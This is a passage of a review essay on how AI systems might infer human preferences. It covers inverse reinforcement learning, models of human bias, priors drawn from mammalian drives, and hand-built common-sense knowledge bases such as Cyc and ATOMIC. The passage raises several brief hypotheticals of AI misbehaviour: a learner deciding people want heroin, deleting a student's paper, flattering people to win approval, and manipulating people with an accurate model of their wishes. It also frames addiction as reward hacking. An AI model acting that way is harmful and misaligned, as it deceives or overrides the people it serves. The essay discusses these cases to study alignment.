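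In physics, a tie like this would be harmless. Armstrong's post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* describes a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. The two theories give the same predictions, so no evidence could favour Einstein's over the other, and the choice between them makes no practical difference. But a helper has to act on the reward function, and the last column of the table shows how much its actions can differ. A commenter on the post gives a more disturbing example, in which an AI might decide that a person who drinks coffee every morning doesn't really want it. By similar reasoning, it might decide that people really want heroin and are mistaken not to try it, since those who do try it go on to behave as if they want it.

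### The usual assumptions about human error

Most inverse reinforcement learning avoids the problem by fixing the planner in advance. The simplest choice is to assume that people act optimally. The more common one is Boltzmann rationality, which allows for random mistakes and makes costly ones rarer. The probability of action a in situation s is

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

where the sum runs over all the available actions a′, and Q and β stand for expected reward and reliability, as before.

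With two options, the formula implies that β times the difference between their Q values equals the logarithm of the odds of choosing the first. If a person smokes on nine evenings out of ten, the odds are 9 to 1 and the logarithm is about 2.2, which is positive, so the learner infers that the person prefers smoking. It would infer the same about anything a person does more than half the time. Boltzmann rationality therefore excludes three of the four explanations in the table before the learner sees any data. It is a normative assumption, although papers usually present it as a model of noise.

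It is reasonable to assume that people's mistakes are random when they are slips, such as pressing the wrong button. But many human mistakes are systematic. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, but a learner that allows only for random error cannot distinguish this student from one who overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later.

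Researchers can instead build known biases into their model of how a person plans. Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman did this for short-sighted planning and for hyperbolic discounting, in which people give disproportionate weight to the near future. Someone who discounts like this may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but take the $100 when the thirtieth day arrives. The researchers' algorithm infers the bias and the preferences together.

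A person's bias can make their preferences easier to infer, provided the bias is modelled correctly. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives an example in which two rewards lie near a hole. A rational person stays away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so their behaviour doesn't reveal which one they prefer. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which reveals their preference.

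The drawback is that somebody has to choose the right bias. Shah and colleagues point out that if a learner attributes the student's behaviour to hyperbolic discounting, it may infer that the student enjoys writing late into the night. It could then delete the unfinished paper so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

### Learning the biases from data

Shah and colleagues tested whether a neural network could learn the planner, so that nobody has to specify the person's biases. Because Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem rules out doing this without assumptions, they assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. They also assumed either that the learner knows the person's reward function for some tasks or that the person is close to optimal. They built in near-optimality by first training the network to imitate a simulated optimal agent.

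The demonstrators were simulated too. Some were short-sighted, some were overconfident or too cautious, and some discounted future rewards hyperbolically, with and without random noise. Each moved around small grids containing seven squares with positive or negative rewards. To score each method, the researchers used it to infer the reward function, planned optimally with the result, and measured how much of the maximum possible reward the plan earned.

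| How the learner models the demonstrator | Average percentage of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assumes optimality | 67.0 |
| Assumes Boltzmann rationality | 79.7 |
| Learns the planner, with rewards known for some tasks | 89.5 |
| Learns the planner, starting from near-optimal weights | 86.4 |
| Learns the planner, without the near-optimal start | 2.6 |

The last row illustrates the theorem. The version without the near-optimal start learned almost worthless reward functions, yet it predicted behaviour best. When the researchers moved the walls, it predicted the optimal demonstrator's actions with 72.4% accuracy, compared with 63.6% for the version with that start. The biased demonstrators showed the same pattern. Accurate prediction is therefore poor evidence that a system has learned what someone wants.

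The first four rows favour learning the planner, but Shah and colleagues were cautious about it because their network only approximates planning. When they replaced it with an exact planning algorithm, the score for an optimal demonstrator rose from 86.9% to 98.1%, and the exact algorithm also did well on demonstrators with a bias but no noise. They concluded that, for now, approximating planning hurt performance more than learning the biases helped. However, the exact algorithm scored below 9% on two of the noisy demonstrators. Better planning networks would reduce the loss from approximation, but they would still need the assumption about near-optimality or known rewards.

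Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022), in *Optimal Behavior Prior*, started by assuming that people act near-optimally, then let data correct that assumption. They note that a network with random weights in effect predicts that people behave randomly, when people are usually closer to optimal. They first trained a network to play a cooperative cooking game well with a copy of itself, then fine-tuned it on twenty games played by a simulated human. A network trained on the same games from random weights delivered no soups when paired with itself. The network that started from near-optimal play delivered soups, and AI partners trained to cooperate with it did better on most kitchen layouts than partners trained with the other network, though sometimes only slightly.

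The two networks had almost the same prediction error. The simulated human spent more than half the time waiting, so the network that started from random weights could do well by predicting "wait" too often. This is another case where a prediction score reveals little. But the experiment did not test whether a learner can discover what people want, because the researchers knew that everyone in the game wants soup.

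### What a wrong model of the person costs

No model of human error will be exactly right, so it matters how quickly the inferred reward function gets worse as the model becomes less accurate. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which errors the standard models tolerate. A learner that assumes optimality has no guarantee under any misspecification. If the learner assumes Boltzmann rationality instead, the person's choices don't have to follow the formula exactly. The learner will still infer a reward function with the right optimal behaviour as long as the person chooses the best action in each situation more often than any other, and every other action at least occasionally. The craving smoker fails this condition because they choose the worse action most often.

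A wrong value of β does not change the ranking of policies. If the learner thinks people are half as reliable as they are, it infers rewards twice as large, which rank all policies in the same order. A wrong discount rate, or a wrong model of how actions affect the world, is much more serious. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies identically, to 1. If the learner's discount rate is even slightly wrong, the distance between the inferred and true reward functions cannot be guaranteed to be below 0.5, a distance at which the two are nearly unrelated.

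The reason is a kind of bonus that leaves behaviour unchanged. Let γ be the person's discount rate, and choose any number Φ(s) for each situation s. Add to the reward function a bonus of

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for moving from situation s to situation s′. Over a whole sequence of actions, the bonuses cancel except for a constant that depends on the starting point, so the person behaves as before. If the learner uses a slightly different rate γ′, a remainder of (γ − γ′)Φ(s′) is left over at each step. With Φ at one million and rates that differ by 0.001, the remainder is 1,000 per step, enough to swamp an ordinary reward.

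The worst cases involve enormous bonuses and penalties that happen to cancel out, and few people's wishes are like that. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the set of possible reward functions might remove such cases, provided that the true one remains in the set. A good prior over what people want would make these cases unlikely without ruling them out.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They too found a bad worst case, in which an arbitrarily small error in the model of the person leads to a very large error in the reward. But to construct it, they had to distort the person's behaviour at exactly the actions in the data. Under a condition called strong log-concavity, they proved that

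expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/k) × average error in the model of the person

where k is a positive constant and the average is over the situations the person actually encounters. The condition roughly requires that if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further never makes that action attractive again. It sounds natural, although they found a simple navigation problem that violates it.

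Hong and colleagues then tested the relationship on grids, on a simulated lunar lander and on flights by ten people. The learner had to infer the position of the landing pad from how the pilots flew. People tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the team made the learner's model of the pilots more accurate, the learner's estimate of the pad's position improved steadily, with no sudden failures.

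Skalse and Abate object that the proof assumes only one reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true. They also object to measuring error by the ordinary distance between reward functions. A very weak liking for smoking and a very weak dislike of it are numerically close, but they lead to opposite actions.

The two sets of results are compatible because they answer different questions. Skalse and Abate ask what a learner can guarantee when the person might want almost anything. In the lander experiment, a slightly wrong model of the pilots did little harm because the learner already knew that they wanted to land on the pad and only had to find the pad. For the smoker, the learner does not even know whether the reward is positive or negative, and a wrong model can reverse the answer.

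### How people manage, and whether more evidence helps

People work out each other's wishes every day, and they often agree about who is making a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that their theorem applies to human observers too, so people must share normative assumptions that they did not get from observing behaviour. The infants' expectation of efficient action may be one such assumption. People's everyday success is good evidence that workable assumptions exist and that a mind can hold them. But agreement alone doesn't show that the assumptions are correct, since people with the same background can make the same errors.

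One of the conference reviewers objected on more practical grounds that the paper involved no human participants and that existing methods already perform well enough despite the ambiguity. The second point is fair for machines that learn a skill by imitation. A robot that copies an expert's driving can do well with the wrong reward function, as long as it drives the same way. The ambiguity becomes a problem when a machine is supposed to help people change their behaviour, for example to give up smoking.

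Asking people what they want still requires assumptions, because in Armstrong and Mindermann's set-up speaking is one more action, and the planner produces it just as it produces the smoking. Believing the answer means assuming that people mostly know what they want and say so. That is sensible, and much better than assuming that people want whatever they do. But it needs exceptions for politeness, pressure and self-deception, and those exceptions are normative assumptions too.

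The theorem doesn't cover data from the brain, which go beyond behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker player, Alice, who holds a very strong hand against a confident opponent, Bob, and calls his bet. She may want the money and think, from the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and think from his confidence that he holds the one hand that beats hers. Alice makes the same call in both cases but follows a different procedure in each. An observer who could see the procedure could tell the cases apart, but would first have to know which part of it represents her chance of winning. The parts of a human brain aren't labelled, so a scan of the smoker might reveal two competing processes without showing which of them is the person's real preference.

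Another suggestion is to keep Occam's razor but measure simplicity in a more human programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that their results depend on the language. The true pair would be the simplest explanation in a language that represented it with the single character 0. The complexities that two languages assign to the same explanation can differ by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a translator between them, but that amount can be arbitrarily large. Including running time in the measure doesn't help, because the planner that always outputs π takes hardly any longer to run than π itself.

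A language with short words for craving, regret and giving in would make the fourth explanation of the smoker easy to state and the anti-rational one awkward. This could well work, but those words are short because generations of people with similar assumptions have needed them, so a learner that uses the language also gets the human prior. A model trained on human writing might acquire a similar prior, perhaps together with people's mistakes about one another, such as overestimating how rational others are.

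More recent work looks for evidence in a person's other preferences. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, points out that behaviour reveals nothing about most of what people care about. He has never had to run from a scorpion in his bedroom, but he would certainly prefer not to find one there. Other people can predict this because they know he values his health. He proposes that machines should likewise infer preferences from other preferences, using a model of what the person believes. In his formula, the value of an outcome o is

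V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

Here r(o) is how much the person values o for its own sake. The impact of o on another outcome x is how much o changes the expected value of x, according to the person's beliefs.

Suppose a smoker gets 5 units of pleasure from smoking and values staying healthy at 100 and falling ill at 0. If the smoker believes that smoking lowers the chance of staying healthy from 90% to 89%, the expected loss is 1 unit, so smoking is worth 4. If smoking actually lowers that chance to 70%, the expected loss is 20 units, and smoking would be worth −15 to the same person with accurate beliefs.

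The person's other preferences and beliefs give the learner more to work with than the smoking alone, and a false belief is a more informative explanation than random noise. But the learner has to infer these too, and de Font-Reaulx assumes people are reasonably rational in pursuing what they value. He also leaves open whether an AI should help someone smoke if they want to only because of a false belief about their health. More observation can't settle this, because the case already specifies what the person enjoys, values and believes. Somebody has to decide whether a wish that depends on a mistake counts as what the person wants.

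## Proposals to start from the drives humans share with other mammals

If behaviour can't show which reward function a person has, the learner needs another reason to consider some reward functions more probable than others. Biology could provide one. People are mammals, and a parent is unlikely to be feeding a child out of hatred, for reasons that also apply to dogs and rats. In 2016 Sarma and Hay proposed that a machine should start with assumptions about human values drawn from this shared inheritance and learn the rest by observation.

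### Mammalian values, cognition and culture

Sarma and Hay name three sources of human values: mammalian values, human cognition and cultural development. They propose building only the mammalian values into the machine at the start. They argue that a system can pick up the cultural part later, much as children learn customs about food without living through the history behind them. They imagine such a system working through the world's literature, films and internet traffic, and gradually refining its model of what people value.

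Sarma and Hay also suspect that this core is simpler than human conflicts make it seem. Suppose one friend wants Indian food for dinner and another wants Italian. If the first just wants something spicy and the second wants noodles, a Thai restaurant will please both. Sarma and Hay suggest that many conflicts between cultures are similar and that a more intelligent system might find the solutions. But people can also fight because they value the same thing. Territoriality is on Sarma and Hay's list of shared emotions, and when two groups want the same valley, there is no similar option that gives both what they want.

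Sarma and Hay accept the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so their proposal does not assume that AI systems are naturally like people. They use the term *anthropomorphic bias* for the assumption that an arbitrary AI would behave like a human, usually a malevolent one, as in films. *Anthropomorphic design* means deliberately building a particular system to share features with the human mind. The case for such design depends on rejecting the bias, since nobody would need to build in human-like motives if they appeared by themselves.

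### Panksepp's seven emotional systems

Sarma and Hay draw the content of the mammalian part from affective neuroscience, which studies the brain circuits behind emotion. Jaak Panksepp and Lucy Biven describe seven emotional systems common to mammals and write the systems' names in capitals.

| System | What it does | Brain regions linked to it |
|---|---|---|
| SEEKING | Drives exploration, such as the search for food or shelter, and enables the other systems | Dopamine pathways around the ventral tegmental area and nucleus accumbens |
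| RAGE | Directs an animal against a specific threat | Medial amygdala, medial hypothalamus, periaqueductal gray |
| FEAR | Makes an animal freeze at first, and later flee or fight | Central amygdala, anterior and medial hypothalamus, periaqueductal gray |
| LUST | Leads to courtship and reproduction | Anterior and ventromedial hypothalamus |
| CARE | Produces tenderness towards loved ones, especially offspring | Ventromedial hypothalamus, oxytocin system |
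| PANIC/GRIEF | Causes distress at separation and so drives animals towards company | Periaqueductal gray, ventral septal area, anterior cingulate |
| PLAY | Builds bonds and survival skills in the young | Midline thalamus, less precisely located |

Sarma and Hay present both behavioural and anatomical evidence. Different mammals show similar behaviours, and researchers have linked these to brain regions that mammals share, most of them below the cortex. Panksepp held that species differ much more in their higher cortical abilities than in these older regions. This evidence makes a common emotional inheritance plausible but explains little about how the systems work. The hypothalamus appears in four rows of the table and the periaqueductal gray in three, so knowing the region is not enough to identify the system or what it computes.

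Sarma and Hay suggest testing their idea by applying inverse reinforcement learning to large collections of videos, some of people and some of other mammals, and comparing the inferred reward functions. The comparison would be informative, but each reward function would still depend on an assumption about how the person or animal plans.

### Fewer examples, fewer mistakes

Sarma and Hay argue that a system with a better starting point is safer because it needs fewer examples and so does less harm while it learns. The odds calculation for the household pet illustrated this argument. They add that an informative prior might make some safety methods practical that would otherwise need too much computation.

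The argument is sound if the mammalian prior is more accurate than the alternative, which depends on the case. CARE gives the robot a reason to expect that a family will be attached to an animal they feed and stroke, but it doesn't help the robot predict which animals the family eats, because that is cultural.

A learner that relied heavily on a prior based on drives humans share with other mammals might initially infer that a smoker who wants to quit would rather keep smoking. Craving is plausibly one of these drives, while the wish to quit may depend on knowing that smoking can cause illness decades later.

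### Replication and simulated animals

A prior taken from neuroscience can only be as reliable as the neuroscience. Sarma, Hay and Safron (2017), in *AI Safety and Reproducibility*, therefore called on researchers to replicate the important findings before using them to design AI. They wanted to start with "linchpin" results, which would raise confidence in a whole body of work if confirmed. Laboratories have had trouble repeating the helper experiments with infants, which shows why this was good advice. Sarma and colleagues accepted that replication would suit only some of the relevant results, and proposed structured discussions among experts to resolve other disputes.

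A year later, *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (Sarma, Safron and Hay, 2018) added a plan based on simulated animals. Researchers would model the nervous systems of a nematode worm (302 neurons), a fruit fly (about 100,000) and a zebrafish (about 10 million), and let each control a simulated body. They could then modify the models and run safety tests on them. For example, they could measure how prone a simulated animal is to addiction, then add a module to reduce that risk. The paper treats addiction as a form of reward hacking, which means collecting reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

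Worms are very different from humans, but Sarma and colleagues argue that simple animals may still offer clues to human values, because insects share many chemical motivational systems with vertebrates. They also revised the original division of human values, adding a separate category for inborn rewards that take specifically human forms, such as storytelling, gift giving and belonging to a group. This is an improvement, since a prior based only on what all mammals share would miss these motives.

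Sarma and his co-authors did not build or test a value-learning system in any of the three papers. They called the 2018 paper largely descriptive, and its one practical step was a web page for collecting suggestions for studies to replicate. No experiment yet supports the claim that a mammalian prior would make a machine learn faster or more safely.

### Inborn drives as a reward function

Steven Byrnes has spent several years trying to work out how human drives operate as an algorithm. In *Two subsystems* (revised 2026), he groups the parts of the brain that learn from scratch into a Learning Subsystem. The Steering Subsystem consists mostly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, and its circuits come from the genes. The Steering Subsystem contains the innate drives, which act as the reward function for the rest of the brain, making pain bad and eating when hungry good.

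On this view, a squirrel and a person can have similar learning algorithms in the cortex and still want different things. In Byrnes's deliberately simplified example, the squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts and the human's rewards high social status. Similarly, one machine learning algorithm can master either chess or Go, depending on the reward it receives.

Byrnes expects developers of brain-like AI to include a few drives that intelligence requires, such as curiosity. They can also easily invent drives that no animal has, such as a drive to increase a bank balance. But he thinks they will probably leave out the social instincts behind sympathy and guilt, because a system can be capable without them. His main evidence is that some highly capable sociopaths understand ethics well enough to answer questions about it but aren't motivated by it.

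This evidence is informal, but it distinguishes a prior, which helps a machine work out what people want, from a drive, which would make the machine care. Sarma and Hay tend to conflate the two, but a machine could have an excellent prior about human wishes and use it to manipulate people.

### How a fixed circuit could respond to someone's feelings

Social drives are harder to explain than hunger. The cortex stores what it learns as patterns without labels, so a circuit laid down by the genes has no direct way to tell which pattern means "Jun just told me that Xiu thinks I'm cute". Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, he proposes that the brain solves it with four ingredients:

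1. Simple detectors in the brainstem respond to faces, voices and ways of walking. They switch on a signal that means roughly "I am thinking of another person".
2. Other parts of the brain learn to predict this signal, so a thought about someone who is absent can also switch it on.
3. The brainstem controls attention and the rate of learning. If someone notices a spider while daydreaming about Taylor Swift, their attention jumps to the spider, and they learn to fear spiders instead of the singer.
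4. When the signal for another person comes on, the brain briefly stops attending to its own body. Any feeling represented in the cortex at that moment probably belongs to the other person, and the brainstem can treat it that way.

Byrnes uses these ingredients to build what he calls a compassion/spite circuit. Leaving out many details, it amounts to

reward = importance × friendship × the other person's apparent pleasure

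where friendship is positive for friends and negative for enemies. A friend's pain makes the last term negative, so the reward is negative and the observer wants the pain to stop. For an enemy, the two minus signs cancel and the pain is rewarding. Byrnes thinks the same circuit also makes people want approval. It responds strongly to eye contact, and someone making eye contact is usually thinking about the person they are looking at.

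The animal evidence is suggestive at best. Byrnes cites experiments in which rats chose the arm of a maze that helped another rat, or freed a trapped rat if they were on friendly terms with it. He acknowledges that a simpler mechanism could explain both behaviors, such as rats finding another rat's happy squeaks rewarding. He is very confident in the division into two subsystems but calls the specific social circuits speculative. The Transmitter (2025) describes the theory of circuits for threat and motivation as "still a pretty open field" in its introduction to an interview with Ann Kennedy, who studies them.

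Byrnes developed the hypothesis further in *Social drives 1* (2025), where he split the circuit's output into four rewards he named sympathy, approval, schadenfreude and provocation. A third preprint version of the main paper, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), appeared in May.

Applying it to AI has gone less well. In *My AGI safety research*, his review of 2025, Byrnes wrote that putting human-like social instincts into an AI's reward function has "severe issues" that might not be solvable. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), after four months of working directly on the question, he still called finding code that leads to good prosocial motives "an unsolved problem". The brain-like systems he has in mind don't exist yet, and he expects them to be more like the agents that learned Atari games and Go in the 2010s than like language models.

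### Named emotions and usable reward functions

The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett disputes the kind of evidence behind Panksepp's list. She holds that people mostly construct emotions through social inference, instead of inheriting them as fixed programs. As Sarma and colleagues summarise her objection, the existing literature may rest on questionable interpretations of studies that are hard to generalise and use methods of uncertain reliability.

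In *Why Emotions Are Situated Conceptualizations*, Barrett recalls that she needed objective criteria to check how accurately people report their feelings, so she reviewed research on facial expressions, bodily changes and brain activity. If her view is right, a word such as "fear" may cover many different states, and a machine that starts with seven fixed emotions may have the wrong list of hypotheses.

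Byrnes looked at a similar dispute in *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions*. Ekman defends the existence of basic emotions, and Barrett disputes it. Byrnes concludes that each is right to reject the view they attack, and that they disagree less than they think. He believes that people have inborn circuits, but that these don't correspond one-to-one with English emotion words. His view supports the idea of inborn drives but weakens the case for the seven systems, because designers can't rely on the systems' names.

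They would have trouble using the names anyway. A phrase like "tenderness towards loved ones" can't serve as a reward function until somebody specifies who the loved ones are and how much their comfort matters relative to their safety. A commenter on the essay *The heritability of human values* (2022) guesses that the inborn reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of pseudocode to describe, while an adult's desires would take millions or billions. If that is roughly right, the inborn part is short enough to write down, but people first have to find out what it is.

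### Rage, fear and spite

The mammalian proposal would be dangerous if it made RAGE one of a household robot's own motives, because the robot could then fly into a rage. RAGE is useful when it is only part of the robot's model of people, since a robot that never expects anger will misread an argument.

Sarma and Hay are unclear about whether the machine should only use mammalian values to infer what people want or also have those values itself. They describe mammalian values as a prior over the values the machine is trying to infer, but they also describe desirable behaviour as "mammalian values merged with AI cognition". They quote with approval Stuart Russell's principle that a machine should have no innate desire to protect itself, which is hard to reconcile with giving it a FEAR system of its own.

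Designers may find it difficult to leave out the drives they don't want, because compassion and spite in Byrnes's circuit come from the same mechanism and differ only in the sign of the friendship term. A designer might fix that sign as positive, but the machine would still have a drive for approval, which it could satisfy by flattering people.

Byrnes worries most that human social instincts may work well only in an agent that runs at human speed and lives among others of comparable power. He has hope because at least a few people turn out wise and kind, so such instincts can sometimes lead to good results. That is some evidence, but people with much the same instincts have also become tyrants.

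### Turner's argument about the genome

Alex Turner raised a more basic problem in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022). Suppose a designer wants an AI to value trees. The network may well learn what a tree is, but before training nobody can say where in the network that concept will be. Turner argues that genes likewise can't attach fear directly to the concept of death, because they can't specify in advance which neurons will represent it. They can attach a reaction to signals that arrive at a predictable place, such as those from the eye, so an inborn detector for cute faces is possible.

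Genes might still be able to find concepts if concepts usually develop in the same places relative to one another. Turner replies that people blind from birth develop very different functional areas. If caring about others depended on a circuit that checked a particular location, these people should lack that concern, and he does not believe they do.

One critic responded that evolution had built control circuits before the cortex appeared, and linked the two through signals from the body. The cortex learns to predict those signals, so the thought of a dangerous-looking person with a weapon sets off the old fear response. Turner agreed that he should have discussed this, but asked for evidence that it gives genes meaningful access to abstract concepts. He put the chance that genes can access several interesting mental events at 4% in the original post, then changed it to 8% and later 3%.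 He raised it to 30% in October 2024, after researchers found a way to steer what a neural network learns towards particular parts of the network.

Byrnes's four ingredients are a more detailed answer to the same problem, and he concedes part of Turner's point. In *I don't think that theory [social status] explains quite as much*, he argues that genes can make people want social status indirectly, but that no genetic mechanism could be specific enough to target status itself.

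*The heritability of human values* uses behaviour genetics, the study of how genetic differences contribute to differences between people, to criticise Turner's wider theory of values. But values can be heritable even if no gene specifies them. In Byrnes's account, someone who hardly reacts to other people until they make eye contact will tend to develop a strong wish for admiration and weaker compassion. Genes that affected only the strength of that reaction would therefore influence the adult's values.

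If Turner and Byrnes are roughly right, genes provide simple drives that lead to human values through years of human experience, so designers can't copy a finished set of values from biology. A machine with the same drives but a very different upbringing could come to value something else.

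## Writing common sense and social norms down by hand

Designers who can't copy human values from biology could still write down what adults know. The robot that cooked the family's pet would have behaved better with one more rule, that people don't eat their pets. But its designers never thought of that rule, and adults know an enormous number of others that are just as obvious. In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started a project called Cyc to write them all down. Later projects collected statements from the public, rather than from engineers, about what people intend and what they find acceptable.

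### Why Lenat put knowledge before learning

Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, began with the weaknesses of expert systems, which are programs that apply a specialist's rules. These programs often did well in their own field but failed on problems their builders had not foreseen, because they lacked the general knowledge a human specialist would fall back on. Lenat and his co-authors doubted that machine learning could provide this knowledge. A child who asks whether a Volkswagen will grow up to be a big car is learning by comparing a new thing with something familiar, though the comparison is a poor one. People learn this way because they already know many things, whereas a program that knows almost nothing has nothing to use for comparison.

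Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, made an argument about priors without using the word. His example was a sentence about police who arrested demonstrators "because they feared violence". "They" means the police, but if "feared" becomes "advocated", it means the demonstrators. Readers can tell because they know about police and demonstrators. A program could learn the same things by reading, but it would need to know them already to understand what it read. Lenat thought the only solution was to "prime the pump" by writing about a million statements by hand. He expected the program to start learning the rest for itself in the mid-1990s.

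Many of the statements are too obvious for anyone to say, such as that people have to be awake to eat, or that half a lump of peanut butter is still peanut butter but half a table is not a table. To find such knowledge, Cyc's staff read ordinary texts and looked for what the writer had taken for granted. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) gives the example of a horse led into a barn "while its head was still wet". Readers know the head is the horse's because horses have heads and barns don't. The staff then generalized each statement as far as they could, so this one became a rule about all animals.

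### A rule, a deduction and a context

Cyc stores its rules in a logical language. One of them is

(∀x)(∀y) ((is-a(x, Person) ∧ parent(x, y)) ⇒ loves(x, y))

which means that for any x and y, if x is a person and a parent of y, then x loves y. Lenat and Marcus show how Cyc could use this rule to work out whether someone who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling. It needs five more rules: a daughter is a child of her parent, a first step is a significant achievement, someone who sees an event knows who did what, people are happy when they learn that a loved one has achieved something significant, and happy people smile. The program assumes that the parent is not smiling and looks for a contradiction:

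1. The girl is the parent's child, so the parent loves her.
2. The parent saw her walk, so the parent knows that she walked.
3. She had never walked before, so this was a significant achievement.
4. The parent is therefore happy, and so is smiling.
5. This contradicts the assumption, so the program rejects the assumption.

These rules are true only by default, because some parents don't love their children and some happy people don't smile. If each of the six rules held independently in 95% of cases, all six would hold in only about 74%. Cyc doesn't do this calculation. The project at first gave every statement a numerical certainty, but Lenat concluded that this became unmanageable when dozens of people were making up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules.

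Cyc instead collects arguments for and against each answer and usually favours the more specific ones. In one example, Fred is a Spaniard who lives in a city where most people speak Basque. Cyc concludes that he speaks Basque at home, even though most Spaniards speak Spanish. This works as a default. Unlike a prior probability, though, it doesn't specify how much evidence about Fred it should take to change the answer.

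Exceptions often depend on the situation, so Cyc groups its rules into contexts called *microtheories*. The rules in a microtheory share assumptions, such as the year, place or culture. For example, the statement that several Jedi exist can be true in Cyc's Star Wars microtheory and false in its real-world one. For the household robot, engineers could write one microtheory for homes with pets, where a rabbit is a companion, and another for farms, where it is livestock. The robot would still have to work out which kind of place it was in.

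Rules like these could also make normative assumptions visible. An engineer could write a default rule that someone who regrets smoking doesn't really want to smoke, and anyone who disagreed could find the rule and argue for changing it.

### Forty years of Cyc

By 1995 a person-century of work had produced about a million statements. In the 2025 essay *Cyc*, Liu puts the eventual total at 30 million, which took 2,000 person-years and $200 million. That is about 15,000 statements per person-year, at roughly $7 each.

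Reasoning over so many statements was slow. Cyc had a general theorem prover as a last resort, but it ran out of time on more than a million queries in a row. Lenat's company, Cycorp, eventually switched the prover off. By 2023 Cyc relied on more than 1,100 specialised reasoning programs, including one that only balances chemical equations.

Liu concludes that the project failed and finds no evidence that Cyc has general intelligence. Lenat repeatedly predicted that Cyc would soon begin to learn by itself, but it never did. Liu also blames Cycorp's secrecy and isolation from other researchers. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) argues for explicit common sense, but it too suggests that Cyc had little influence on AI research partly because it was closed.

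Lenat and Marcus instead defend Cyc on the grounds that it can show every step of its reasoning and the source of every rule, which language models could not do. In a project with the Cleveland Clinic, researchers had found many unreliable correlations between genetic mutations and diseases, and Cyc looked for a chain of causes that could explain each one. A chain from a mutation to early osteoporosis might also imply that the patient had slightly raised levels of active vitamin D, which the researchers could then check in the records. In Marcus's obituary of Lenat, *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, a fellow researcher says Cyc can express a wider range of human thoughts than any other knowledge base. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, agrees that AI needs a great deal of built-in knowledge, but regards Cyc as a magnificent experiment that showed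 that logic was not enough.

Liu judges Cyc by its original goal, and the verdict is right by that standard. Lenat was wrong about the order in which a machine has to learn. Language models can now tell who "they" refers to in the sentence about the demonstrators, and they learned this from text, using the kind of statistical method Lenat had ruled out. The defence shows that a hand-built system can be useful and easy to check, which is a much smaller claim than the one Cyc was built to prove.

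Lenat's better point is that people leave some common beliefs unsaid. He and Marcus note that a web search for whether people believe cats can breathe finds millions of pages on related questions but none on that one. A system trained on text has to infer such beliefs from what people do write, but developers can also collect them by asking people.

### Crowdsourced intentions

ConceptNet grew out of a project that asked the public to contribute everyday facts. *ConceptNet 5.5* (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2016) describes it as a network of words and phrases joined by labelled links. "A dog has a tail" becomes (dog, HasA, tail). That version has over 21 million links, but more than four fifths come from Wiktionary, an online dictionary. A few of its 36 types of link, such as Desires, CausesDesire and MotivatedByGoal, concern what people want.

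These links are much easier to write than Cyc's rules, but they express less. A link from "dog" to "companion" can't by itself specify that a dog is a companion in a family home but may not be elsewhere. ConceptNet also doesn't usually separate the meanings of a word, so "lead" the metal shares an entry with "lead" the verb.

*ATOMIC* (Sap, Le Bras and colleagues, 2018) is a collection of statements about everyday events that explicitly records people's intentions. The researchers took 24,313 short descriptions of events from stories, books and other texts, and replaced the people's names with "PersonX" and "PersonY". They paid crowd workers to write what probably came before and after each event. The answers make up 877,108 entries, grouped into nine relations. Entries in the xIntent relation complete the phrase "because PersonX wanted to".

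| Event | Because PersonX wanted to | What PersonX wants next | How others feel |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonX pays PersonY a compliment | be nice | chat with PersonY | flattered |
| PersonX makes PersonY's coffee | be helpful | add cream and sugar | grateful |
| PersonX calls the police | report a crime | explain everything to the police | worried |

An xIntent entry is roughly what a stranger would guess about someone's intention after hearing only what they did. A robot that sees someone make coffee for a colleague could use the entry as a prior, starting with "to be helpful" as the most probable intention and revising that if the colleague turned out to be allergic to milk and the coffee contained a lot of it. Up to three workers could each give as many as four answers, so the entries cover several possibilities, but they still describe the usual case and may miss, for example, that someone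 is paying a compliment because they are about to ask for a loan.

Sap and colleagues asked other workers to check a sample of the entries, and the workers accepted 86.2% overall and 91.4% of the intentions. The team also trained neural networks to produce entries for events they had not seen. Judges accepted between 52% and 61% of the intentions, depending on the network. The best network was trained jointly on the relations about voluntary behaviour, such as what people intend and what they want to do next. These networks were small by later standards, so the scores are better evidence of how hard the task was in 2018 than of what a current model could learn from the same entries.

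The checks measure whether one worker finds another's guess plausible, but nobody asked the people who made the coffee whether the guess was right. ATOMIC therefore records how people explain one another's behaviour, including any mistakes they share.

### Rules of thumb for social life

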